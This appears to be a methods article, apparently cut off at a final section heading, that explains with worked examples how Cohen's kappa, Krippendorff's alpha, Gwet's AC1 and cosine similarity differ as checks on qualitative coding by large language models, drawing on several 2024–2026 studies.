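# Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and cosine similarity as checks on LLM-assisted qualitative coding in HCI

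## Qualitative coding, agreement statistics and cosine similarity

Qualitative coding means attaching short labels, or codes, to pieces of text so that a researcher can find, compare and group what people said. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, robots and other interactive systems, routinely code interview transcripts and open-ended survey answers. Many now give part of the work to large language models (LLMs). In *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*, Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and Randazzo (2024) interviewed twenty qualitative researchers and found that adoption was rapid and broad, but that norms for ethical use were lacking and urgently needed.

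Researchers who use an LLM for qualitative coding have to show readers that the coding is sound, and published studies do this with two quite different kinds of measure. Chance-corrected agreement, usually Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, compares the codes that two coders gave to the same pieces of text. Cosine similarity compares two texts after a model has turned each into a list of numbers. Both tend to fall between 0 and 1, so readers can easily interpret one as if it were the other.

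### Codes, codebooks and themes

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) compares a human researcher's analysis of interviews with one by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The interviews come from a study of support tools for disabled university students. After trying out a humanoid robot, one participant said, "The hand gestures were quite lifelike." The human researcher coded this remark as "Body language", and the model coded it as "Lifelike gestures positively noticed". The piece of text that receives a code is called the excerpt, and it may be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole survey answer. The person or model that assigns the code is called the coder.

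Both coders in this case were doing open coding, which means they wrote new codes as they read instead of choosing from a list. In deductive coding, the researcher first fixes a codebook, a list of codes with their definitions and rules of use, and the coder decides only which codes apply. A codebook for robot interviews might include "body language: the participant comments on how the robot moves or gestures". Coders would then decide only whether this code applies to the remark above, so two coders could not differ in how they worded the code. In *Decoding Complexity*, Kirsten, Buckmann and colleagues (2024) used a codebook of 18 internet-connected devices, from laptops to smart toothbrushes, and had coders mark the ones each interviewee used. In many studies, researchers open-code some of the material first and use a fixed codebook for the rest.

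Researchers usually go on to group codes under themes, which are broader patterns of meaning. For instance, *Visualizing Placement Proposals for Window Arrangement in Mixed Reality* (2026) grouped codes about placing windows freely and adjusting them finely under the theme "Perceived Control". Thematic analysis, the family of methods that works this way, is by far the most popular form of qualitative analysis in HCI, according to *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026).

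### What language models do in coding

One use of an LLM in qualitative coding is to propose codes. In *Credibility Matters* (Kropiunig, Kremer and Haslhofer, 2026), GPT-4 suggested about 60 labels for segments of thirteen interviews with cryptocurrency influencers. The researchers kept 32 after removing duplicates, moralising labels and labels that diagnosed the speaker. Two human coders independently read the same transcripts and added another 19. The model was not used again in the analysis, so a bad suggestion wasted little more than reading time, provided the researchers recognised it as bad.

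Applying a codebook gives the model much more influence over the result. For an experiment in *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) had 200 people learn about a street redesign and discuss it with chatbots. The researchers wrote the codebook with some help from an LLM, and two Claude models then coded the material sentence by sentence. A third model settled their disagreements, and two of the researchers confirmed or corrected each tag. *GenAI Is No Silver Bullet for Qualitative Research in Software Engineering* (2026), which covers a neighbouring field, finds the best evidence for bounded tasks like this one, with stable labels and short excerpts, and weaker evidence for open-ended interpretation.

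A model can also apply the codebook only as a second coder. The researcher's coding remains the result, and the model's is compared with it. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), three LLMs applied the researcher's codebook without seeing the researcher's decisions or one another's. The models and the researcher had divided the interviews into different excerpts, so the team used the researcher's excerpts to calculate agreement. GPT 5.2's coding agreed most with the researcher's, while Gemini 3's had the lowest agreement with the researcher's and the other models'.

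The last common task is writing theme summaries. In a clinical example, *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder*, Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues (2025) gave three LLMs the life-story interviews of 24 hospital patients and asked for a full thematic analysis. The models returned between 5 and 11 themes, each with a short description, compared with 12 in the original human analysis. Such output doesn't record which excerpts belong to which theme, which limits how it can be checked.

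### Reliability and validity

A second coder shows whether the coding depends on who did it. If the second coder makes the same decisions with the same codebook, those decisions come from the definitions. If not, the disagreements often reveal the problem, such as two codes that overlap or a definition that covers less than its author thought.

Agreement between coders is evidence of reliability, but it cannot establish validity. In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) describe a reliable measure as one that produces the same answer and a valid measure as one that gives the correct answer. Suppose two coders both file the remark about lifelike gestures under "body language". Their coding of that excerpt is reliable, but it could still be a poor reading if the participant was struck by how human the robot seemed and mentioned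 the gestures only as an example.

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) treats reliability as a prerequisite for validity, because when coders are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the coding scheme does not suit the data. But agreement does not establish validity, since two observers can share a prejudice and agree on a mistake. Two language models with similar training could plausibly do the same.

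The second coder also has to be independent. Hausladen and colleagues report kappas between 0.81 and 1.00 across themes, with a mean of 0.92, for the written proposals that participants sent to the city. That would be excellent agreement between two people coding independently, but the human reviewer saw the model's codes and corrected them in place. Hausladen and colleagues state explicitly that the result reflects verification, not independent double-coding. A reviewer may well accept a passable code that they would never have chosen without seeing it first.

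McDonald and colleagues found agreement statistics in only about one in nine qualitative papers at two leading HCI conferences between 2016 and 2018. Some interpretive researchers reject these statistics on principle.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest figure is percent agreement, the share of excerpts on which two coders made the same decision:

p_o = number of excerpts with the same decision / total number of excerpts

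The "o" stands for "observed". Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

| | Coder A: statement | Coder A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Coder B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so p_o is 0.70. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance. Two coders who assign labels at random would agree half the time with two equally likely categories, and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is higher when the categories are uneven. If 95% of utterances are statements, two coders who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

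Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is expected agreement, the share of excerpts on which the coders would agree if each assigned codes at random at their own actual frequencies. It is calculated by multiplying the two coders' shares for each category and adding the products. Coder A used "statement" for 30% of the utterances and "request" for 70%, while coder B used them for 40% and 60%, so p_e = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. The denominator, 0.46, is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and the numerator, 0.16, is the amount the coders achieved. Kappa is therefore 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

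Correcting for chance can considerably change how agreement results compare. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a survey of software engineering research, two people coded 88 papers by the problem each addressed, with 22 options, and by the paper's research posture. They agreed on 65.9% of the problem codes and 86.4% of the posture codes, but the kappas were much closer, at 0.624 and 0.680. Solving the kappa formula for p_e gives an expected chance agreement of about 9% for problem and about 57% for posture. Percent agreement and kappa can differ much more when one value of a code is far more common than the others. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) reports one condition, in a mathematics-education dataset, with percent agreement of 0.93 and a kappa of 0.20.

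Kappa as defined here assumes that each excerpt falls into exactly one category, but an interview excerpt often has several codes. Researchers usually handle this by treating each code as a separate yes-or-no decision, computing kappa for each, and reporting the average or the range. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also corrects for chance, but it works with any number of coders, allows missing data, and can treat some disagreements as larger than others.

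It helps to check which decisions a published figure covers. Kropiunig and colleagues report 82% agreement and an alpha of 0.78 for their two human coders, and say they calculated reliability over yes-or-no decisions. The two numbers cannot both come from those decisions. With two options, alpha's expected agreement is at least about one half, so 82% agreement would give an alpha of at most about 0.64. The percentage presumably measures agreement on something else, such as whole segments.

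The threshold for acceptable agreement is largely a matter of custom. Krippendorff, as quoted by McDonald and colleagues, recommends an alpha of at least 0.800, or at least 0.667 where tentative conclusions are acceptable. A popular scale labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its inventors admitted that it is arbitrary. The difficulty of the task matters too. In the study by Kirsten and colleagues, two human coders reached a kappa of 0.97 when listing devices, 0.83 for apps and their uses, and 0.63 for the sources people trust on digital security. On the same tasks, GPT-4, now an old model, scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.56 against the humans' agreed coding when its prompt contained no examples. The later tasks required more interpretation, but they also had longer excerpts and codebooks, so we can't tell from the study how much each factor lowered agreement.

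### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Cosine similarity starts from an embedding, a vector of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. The vectors are long: *SFT-TA* (2025), which compares themes written by LLMs with themes written by people, uses an embedding model that produces up to 3,072 numbers per text. Developers train these models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors **u** and **v** then serves as a score of likeness:

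cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying each number in **u** by the matching number in **v** and adding the results. Dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The score ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The formula has no term like p_e, so a cosine of 0 means that the vectors for two texts are at right angles and doesn't indicate how often two coders would agree by chance.

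Markelius and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.561 between "Body language" and "Lifelike gestures positively noticed", the codes for the remark about gestures. This was their second-highest score for any pair of codes. The highest, 0.639, was between "Concern over ableism and other biases" and the model's "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". The researchers still rated the model's code as carrying a high risk of misrepresenting the participant, who had explicitly named ableism in a study about disability. The lowest score, 0.042, was between "Breaks it down" and "Robot's encouraging tone soothes anxiety". The participant had mentioned both the step-by-step explanations and the soothing manner. The researchers faulted the model for basing its code on one conspicuous phrase, but the score reflects only that the two codes are about different things.

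### What each score takes as input

Kappa requires both coders to apply the same set of codes to the same excerpts, with a record of what each coder assigned. This suits deductive coding well. With open coding, someone must decide which of the two coders' codes are equivalent before kappa can be calculated.

Calculating cosine similarity requires only two texts, such as the labels two coders gave to one excerpt (as in the robot study), two codebooks, or the reasons a model generates for its decisions. Moskalewicz and colleagues compared every theme summary from one analysis with every summary from another and averaged the cosines, a calculation that does not use the interviews.

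*Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (Matveyenko, Liu et al., 2025) uses both cosine similarity and Cohen's kappa to test Muse, a coding tool from the research organisation RAND. The team compared codebooks that Muse generated from collections of scientific abstracts with the existing subject categories. The codebooks scored about 0.90 on a measure that combined the cosine similarity of the labels with the similarity of the two hierarchies. The team also compared how LLMs and humans applied codes to excerpts, and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 for codes with clear definitions. The codebook score depends only on the labels and hierarchies, so it does not measure whether Muse would apply the codes to the right abstracts.

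## A constructed dataset with perfect cosine similarity and zero kappa

Suppose a researcher has 100 interview excerpts and a codebook with a single code, "privacy concern", for any worry about who can see the participant's data. The researcher and an LLM both read all 100 excerpts and decide whether the code applies to each one.

| | LLM: yes | LLM: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 1 | 9 | 10 |
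| Human: no | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They make the same decision on 82 excerpts, so percent agreement is 82%. Each applied the code to 10% of the excerpts, so expected agreement is p_e = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.

The cosine similarity of their codebooks is 1, because both coders used the same codebook and an embedding model gives the same text the same vector. Each coder applied the code to 10 excerpts and not to the other 90, so the cosine between their counts, (10, 90) and (10, 90), is also 1. Yet the LLM marked only one of the ten excerpts that the human marked. Identical codebooks are an extreme case, but two coders who write very similar ones can disagree about the excerpts just as badly.

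The zero has a simple interpretation. Of the 10 excerpts that the LLM marked, the human marked 1, or 10%. Of the 90 that the LLM left unmarked, the human marked 9, also 10%. The LLM's decision therefore gives no information about the human's. Artstein and Poesio show that when two coders use a code equally often, kappa is exactly the difference between these two shares:

κ = δ/(δ + ε) − ε/(1 − δ − ε)

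Here δ is the share of excerpts that both coders marked (0.01), and ε is the share that only the human marked (0.09), which equals the share that only the LLM marked. The formula gives 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.

### Computing Krippendorff's alpha

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) starts from a table of coincidences, which counts pairs of values regardless of who assigned them. Each excerpt enters the table twice, once with the human's value first and once with the LLM's value first. The one excerpt that both marked adds 2 to the yes–yes cell, the 18 disagreements add 18 to each mixed cell, and the 81 excerpts that neither marked add 162 to the no–no cell.

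| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| No | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Observed disagreement is the share of pairs that don't match:

D_o = (18 + 18)/200 = 0.18

For expected disagreement, imagine writing all 200 values on slips of paper and drawing two. There are 20 × 180 ways to draw a yes and then a no, and 180 × 20 ways to draw a no and then a yes, out of 200 × 199 possible draws:

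D_e = (3600 + 3600)/(200 × 199) = 7200/39800 ≈ 0.1809

These two values give alpha:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e = 1 − 0.18/0.1809 ≈ 0.005

The result is slightly above zero because the first slip does not go back before the second draw. If it did, expected disagreement would be 0.18 and the coefficient would be 0. Whether the slip goes back matters more in small samples. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on six of ten items and alpha is 0.095. Putting the slip back would lower alpha to 0.048.

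Alpha can handle missing values by leaving out any excerpt that has a value from only one coder. This helps when an LLM fails to return an answer, but it causes a problem if the data file has a blank wherever a coder decided against the code. Software that treats those blanks as missing would keep only one of the 100 excerpts, the one that both coders marked. Percent agreement would then be 100%, and alpha would be undefined because expected disagreement would be zero. To avoid this, the file has to record each decision not to apply the code as a "no".

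### The same percent agreement with a common code

Now suppose the code applies much more often. Both coders apply it to 41 excerpts, only the human to 9, only the LLM to 9, and neither to 41. They still agree on 82 excerpts, and the codebooks are still identical. But each coder now uses the code half the time, so expected agreement falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64, and alpha, calculated as before, is also 0.64.

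The LLM's decisions now help predict the human's. The human marked 41 of the 50 excerpts that the LLM marked (82%) and 9 of the 50 that it didn't (18%). Kappa again equals the difference between these two shares, 0.64. Neither percent agreement nor the codebook cosine distinguishes this dataset from the one with the rare code.

### The same excerpts under different names

A dataset can also have perfect kappa and a much lower cosine similarity. Suppose a human marks ten excerpts as "Body language", and an LLM marks the same ten as "Lifelike gestures positively noticed". Markelius and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.561 between these two labels in the robot study. If the researcher decides that both labels stand for the same code, the coders agree on all 100 excerpts, and kappa and alpha are both 1. The cosine similarity is still 0.561 because the wording of the labels has not changed.

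Kappa depends on that matching step. Without it, software would treat the names as two different categories, with "neither" as a third. The coders would then agree only on the 90 excerpts they both left unmarked. Expected agreement would be 0.81 and kappa would be (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or 0.47. A kappa of 1 after matching shows that the two codes pick out the same excerpts in this sample, but the codes could still mean different things if participants always mentioned the two ideas together.

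### Shuffling decisions and renaming codes

These examples are instances of a general point: neither score determines the other.

Take the LLM's 100 decisions in the dataset with the rare code and shuffle them, so that its ten yeses land on ten random excerpts. The codebook and the number of times the LLM used the code stay the same, so both cosines remain 1. Kappa, however, depends on k, the number of excerpts that both coders end up marking. With ten yeses each, the formula reduces to

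κ = (k − 1)/9

Kappa is −0.11 if the two sets of ten do not overlap and 1 if they coincide. A random shuffle produces an average overlap of 10 × 10/100 = 1 excerpt, which is the overlap in the constructed dataset and gives a kappa of 0. About 94% of shuffles produce an overlap of two or fewer excerpts, and therefore a kappa of 0.11 or less.

Now suppose the researcher keeps every coding decision but renames the LLM's codes, replacing "privacy concern" with "worry about data access" or "code 7", and records which name corresponds to which. Every excerpt keeps its place in the table, so kappa and alpha do not change. The cosine similarity between the human's codebook and the LLM's does change, to whatever value the embedding model gives the new pair of texts.

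A codebook cosine of 1 is therefore compatible with any kappa from below zero to 1, and a kappa of 1 is compatible with a high or low cosine. The two scores may still be correlated in real projects, because coders who independently arrive at similar definitions have probably understood the material in similar ways, which could well help them agree on excerpts. Whether they are correlated has to be tested empirically, and a researcher who has measured only one score can't work out the other from it.

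### Averaging cosine similarity over excerpts

Shuffling leaves the codebook cosine unchanged because the calculation doesn't involve excerpts. Researchers can instead compare the two labels on each excerpt and average the results. Shuffling does change this average, but the average isn't corrected for chance.

Suppose each coder labels every excerpt either "privacy concern" or "no privacy concern", and the cosine between the two labels is 0.8. A high value is plausible, since the labels share most of their words. In the dataset with the rare code, 82 excerpts have identical labels and score 1, and the other 18 score 0.8. The average is

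(82 × 1 + 18 × 0.8)/100 = 0.964

even though kappa is 0. In general, if s is the similarity of the two labels, the average is p_o + (1 − p_o)s. It depends only on percent agreement and on s, so the dataset with the common code also scores 0.964. The average could not fall below 0.8 even if the coders disagreed about every excerpt.

We can correct the average for chance in the same way as percent agreement. With the rare code, shuffled decisions would also average 0.964, so the corrected score is 0. With the common code, shuffled decisions would average 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, so the corrected score is (0.964 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.64. These corrected scores equal the two kappas. With only two labels, s cancels out of the corrected score, so the embedding adds nothing. With three or more labels, s no longer cancels, which makes an alpha with a semantic distance possible.

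Some researchers may prefer to average only over excerpts that both coders coded, since an unmarked excerpt has no label to embed. In the dataset with the rare code, this excludes all 18 disagreements and leaves one excerpt, whose two labels are identical and have a cosine of 1.

### What pi, kappa and alpha assume

Kappa and alpha were almost the same in these examples because the two coders used the code equally often. When coders use a code at different rates, the coefficients can differ more because they calculate expected chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each coder's own category frequencies. Scott's pi, an older coefficient with otherwise the same formula, pools the two coders' decisions and assumes that a coder working by chance would use each category at the pooled frequency. Alpha also pools the decisions, and adds the small-sample correction described above.

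*Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a literature review in which two coders decided which of 15 studies to include. One chose four, and the other chose the same four and five more, so they agreed on 10 of the 15.

| Coefficient | Frequencies used for chance | Rare privacy code | 15 studies |
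|---|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi | Pooled | 0 | 0.32 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each coder's own | 0 | 0.39 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled, without replacement | 0.005 | 0.34 |

Kappa is highest for the 15 studies because it calculates chance agreement from each coder's own frequencies. One coder is strict and the other lenient, so expected agreement is 0.45, compared with 0.51 when their frequencies are pooled.

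An LLM that applies a code more freely than the researcher would produce the same pattern, and methodologists disagree about whether kappa should be higher in that case. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, compare two tables in which coders agree on 65 of 100 items. In one table the 35 disagreements run in both directions, and in the other they all run the same way. Pi is 0.28 for both, while kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.36 when the disagreements are one-sided. (Di Eugenio and Glass print 0.418 for the one-sided table, but their observed agreement of 0.65 and expected agreement of 0.45 give 0.36.)

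Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, regard this as a serious fault. They argue that a systematic difference between coders is evidence of unreliability and should not raise the score. They want coders to be interchangeable, so that the result reflects the coding instructions rather than the habits of two individuals. Di Eugenio and Glass nonetheless prefer kappa for most work on dialogue, because real coders have different habits and pooling their frequencies hides where the disagreement comes from.

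Artstein and Poesio think the two kinds of coefficient measure different things. They imagine an investor who consults an optimistic analyst and a pessimistic one. These analysts will agree less often than two with similar outlooks, so their advice is less reproducible, which pi reflects. But when both recommend the same stock, the investor has more reason to trust the recommendation, which kappa reflects. Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for measuring reliability, but add that the choice seldom matters much in practice. In one of their studies, with 18 coders, using individual instead of pooled frequencies never changed alpha beyond the third decimal place.

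Pooled frequencies seem the better choice for comparing one LLM with one researcher. If the model applies "privacy concern" three times as often as the researcher does, that is usually a problem with the coding and should count against the model. Reporting how often each coder used each code would answer Di Eugenio and Glass's objection, because readers could then see the difference.

All three coefficients calculate chance agreement by multiplying probabilities, which assumes that one coder's random choice doesn't influence the other's. Hayes and Krippendorff also require coders to work independently and apply the same codebook to the same excerpts. The excerpts must be independent of one another and come from something close to a random sample of the material. Interview excerpts are rarely independent, because a participant's remarks often build on earlier ones. When an LLM codes a whole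 transcript in one conversation, its earlier decisions can also influence its later ones.

Kappa, pi and the form of alpha used here weight all disagreements equally. This loses no information with a yes-or-no code, because the only possible disagreement is between yes and no.

### The prevalence objection

Many researchers find it hard to accept a kappa of zero for coders who agree on 82% of excerpts. In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described high agreement with low kappa as a paradox. Di Eugenio and Glass give two examples in which two coders agree on 90 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.80 when the two categories are equally common and about −0.05 with the 95% to 5% split described earlier. They would like to conclude that the coders are in substantial agreement in both cases. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), a comparison of agreement measures, calls kappa and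 alpha the two dominant choices but finds that complaints about such results have grown since 2013.

The best-known alternative comes from the statistician Kilem Gwet, who argues in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) that kappa overestimates chance agreement when a category is very rare or very common. He assumes that coders classify most cases correctly and guess only when unsure, so they can agree by chance only on cases where at least one of them guesses. If a guess is equally likely to be yes or no, they will agree on half of those cases.

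The share of cases with a guess is unknown, so Gwet estimates it from p, the pooled frequency of "yes". Random guessing would push p towards one half, so he takes a frequency far from one half as a sign that the coders guessed little. His estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 at either extreme. Multiplying by one half gives the expected agreement for his coefficient, AC1:

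p_e = 2p(1 − p)

With two categories, AC1's expected agreement never exceeds 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1. For the rare privacy code, p is 0.1 and AC1's expected agreement is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.78. For the common code, AC1 is 0.64, the same as kappa.

AC1 generally stays closer to percent agreement than kappa does. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* applies both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorders. When diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. Their kappas were 0.57, 0.60, 0.74 and 1.00, and their AC1 values were 0.76, 0.84, 0.82 and 1.00. The paper favours AC1 partly because clinicians need confidence in their diagnoses. That is a weak reason to choose a coefficient, since a higher number does not make the diagnoses more consistent.

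### Replies to the objection

Artstein and Poesio accept that high agreement with low kappa is surprising, but they consider it justified. Reliable coders can tell categories apart. When one category is very common, coders can agree most of the time without doing so, and the test of reliability is whether they agree on the rare category. Artstein gives the example of a text with over 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 report that a gene has been renamed. If two coders each marked 200 items and had none in common, they would still agree that about 98% of the text doesn't report a renaming.

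The same reasoning shows a weakness in AC1. Suppose the human marks ten of the 100 excerpts and the LLM never applies the code. They agree on 90 excerpts, and AC1 is 0.89, but kappa is 0. A researcher who relied on AC1 would conclude that the model could take over the coding, although it had found none of the relevant excerpts. AC1 also gives 0.78 to the original dataset, whose decisions match no better than shuffled ones. The problem seems to be AC1's assumption about guessing. An unsure coder who knows that a code is rare will probably leave it off instead of tossing a coin, and Gwet concedes that guesses may not always be evenly split.

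Yet Gwet's model also explains why the objection has some force. Suppose two coders are each right 90% of the time, both when the code applies and when it doesn't, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81% of excerpts and both are wrong on 1%, so they always agree on 82%, however common the code is. The other figures change considerably:

| Excerpts where the code truly applies | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of each coder's yeses that are correct |
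|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 | 50% |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 32% |
| 0% | 82% | 0 | 0.78 | 0% |

The top row corresponds to the dataset with the common code, and the bottom row to the original dataset with the rare one. The original dataset could therefore have come from two fairly accurate coders looking for something that wasn't there, with every yes a mistake. Or the human may have been right throughout, and the LLM missed nine of the ten relevant excerpts. We can't tell which from the table of decisions alone.

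Qualitative researchers mostly use codes to collect excerpts, which they then read, quote and build into themes. If only a third of the excerpts filed under "privacy concern" are about privacy, the collection is a poor basis for a theme, even if the coders were right about 90% of the transcript. Kappa falls as the collection gets worse, while AC1 rises. Kappa and alpha are therefore better guides for this kind of work, as long as readers don't take a result for one code in one set of material as a general measure of the coders' skill. The coders are equally accurate in every row, so a low kappa doesn't prove that they are careless or that the codebook is bad.

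Reporting more figures can make a low kappa easier to interpret. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on yes and agreement on no separately. Agreement on yes is twice the number of excerpts that both coders marked yes, divided by the two coders' total number of yeses. For the rare privacy code this is 2/20, or 0.10, while agreement on no is 162/180, or 0.90. Both figures are 0.82 for the common code. Di Eugenio and Glass consider two extra numbers per category too many, and suggest reporting kappa alongside pi and 2p_o − 1, an adjustment for prevalence by Byrt, Bishop and Carlin. But 2p_o − 1 is 0.64 for both privacy datasets, so it adds no information beyond percent agreement. The four counts in the original table take up little space, and readers can calculate any of these coefficients from them.

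A rare code also requires a larger sample. In the original dataset, kappa would rise from 0 to 0.11 if the coders agreed on one more yes while still marking ten excerpts each. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's recommendation that each category be common enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. Two coders who each use a code 10% of the time will both mark 1% of excerpts by chance, so they would need 500 excerpts, not 100. Researchers could instead select excerpts in which the code is likely to appear, but this changes the prevalence and therefore kappa. The coders in the table above would score 0.64 on a sample where the code applied to half the excerpts, but 0.39 on a full set of interviews where it applied to one in ten.

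## Krippendorff's alpha in two studies of language models as coders

Two studies from 2026 used Krippendorff's alpha to check coding by LLMs. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, compared the codes from 46 models with codes settled by human experts. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* instead measured agreement among a researcher and three models.

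### 46 models and an expert standard

Marston and colleagues ran their benchmark for KoboToolbox, a data collection platform for aid organisations. KoboToolbox offers AI-assisted coding, so it has an interest in the result. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 150 short English transcripts in which refugees describe needs that the aid in their camp has not met. They did not use real interviews because the interviewees had not consented to AI testing. Many transcripts are deliberately difficult, with a speaker who only implies a need or mentions several.

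The codebook had nine codes: food, medical treatment, physical safety, income or cash, education, water and sanitation, inclusivity (covering discrimination), other needs, and unrelated responses. Coders chose one code per transcript, for the speaker's primary need. Two people with experience of humanitarian interviews coded all 150 transcripts independently. They disagreed on eight, which gave an alpha of 0.938. A lead researcher read their reasons and settled the disagreements.

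Each model then coded every transcript seven times from the same codebook, and its most frequent answer became its final code. The 46 models are 20 base models run at various settings, which mostly control how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Alpha against the expert standard | Label | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and above | Reliable | 32 |
| 0.67 to 0.79 | Tentative | 6 |
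| Below 0.67 | Unreliable | 8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.922, and Mistral Large 3 lowest, at 0.169. The reasoning setting could matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.651 without reasoning and 0.838 with it, so a paper that names only the model omits a setting that can move alpha from the bottom tier to the top one.

### Confidence intervals

An alpha from 150 transcripts is an estimate, and another 150 would give a somewhat different value. Hayes and Krippendorff measure this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the pairs of judgments in the data and calculating alpha for each sample. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In their example, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances. Alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. From the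 same samples, they estimated a probability of about 1% that the true alpha was below 0.70 and about 95% that it was below 0.80.

Marston and colleagues calculated intervals for all 46 models and found substantial overlap among the 32 in the top tier, so alpha could not rank most of them. They do not print the intervals, but we can estimate their width. The two human coders' results imply an expected disagreement of 0.053/0.062, or about 0.86. Each transcript that a model codes differently from the standard therefore lowers alpha by about 0.008. The best model's alpha of 0.922 corresponds to about 10 such transcripts, and the lowest in the top tier, 0.807, to about 25. If the transcripts are independent, the interval is roughly 0.88 to 0.97 for the best model and 0.74 to 0.88 for the lowest in the tier. Some models at the bottom of the top tier may well belong in the tier below.

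Two models may differ in quality even if their intervals overlap. All the models coded the same transcripts, so a difficult set would lower every model's alpha. Bootstrapping the difference between two models' alphas would remove much of this shared variation and could distinguish between models whose intervals overlap.

### Near misses and plain errors

Since alpha could not separate the top models, Marston and colleagues used a second stage to look at what kinds of mistakes they made. The human coders had also rated how relevant every other theme was to each transcript. A wrong code could therefore name another important need, a topic that the speaker only mentioned, or something absent from the transcript. The two models below made quite different mistakes:

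| | GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.876 | 0.838 |
| Primary need, as in the standard | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Another important need | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Topic only mentioned | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Theme absent from the transcript | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Invalid answer | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Relevance Score | 91.0% | 92.9% |

The Relevance Score gives full credit for the primary need, half for another important need, 0.15 for a topic that was only mentioned, and none for anything else. It reverses the order of the two models. Sonnet's mistakes were nearly always needs that the speaker had stressed, while GPT-5.4-mini more often reported a need that wasn't there. Marston and colleagues chose the weights by judgment, and the score doesn't correct for chance, but the breakdown of mistakes is useful even to readers who would choose other weights. Of the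 14 models they examined closely, seven met their criterion of naming an absent theme less than 1% of the time.

The percentages in the table cover all seven runs, while alpha uses only each model's most frequent answer, so two models with almost the same match rate can have different alphas. Taking the most frequent answer raised GPT-5.4-mini's agreement with the standard to about 89%, judging by its alpha, but left Sonnet's at about 86%. GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes presumably varied more from run to run, so taking the most frequent answer removed more of them. A model's alpha over seven runs is therefore not a reliable guide to how it would do in a single run.

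A third stage tested particular kinds of transcript, including 19 about discrimination. Under the codebook, a transcript about someone being denied a service because of their identity should be coded "inclusivity", but several models coded the service instead, such as "medical treatment" when a clinic had turned the speaker away. With both models set to low reasoning, o4-mini had an overall alpha of 0.899 but coded fewer than 80% of the discrimination transcripts correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower alpha, 0.853, and coded more than 91% of them correctly. Only about one transcript in eight concerned discrimination, so a model could do badly on those and still have a high alpha.

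### One researcher and three models

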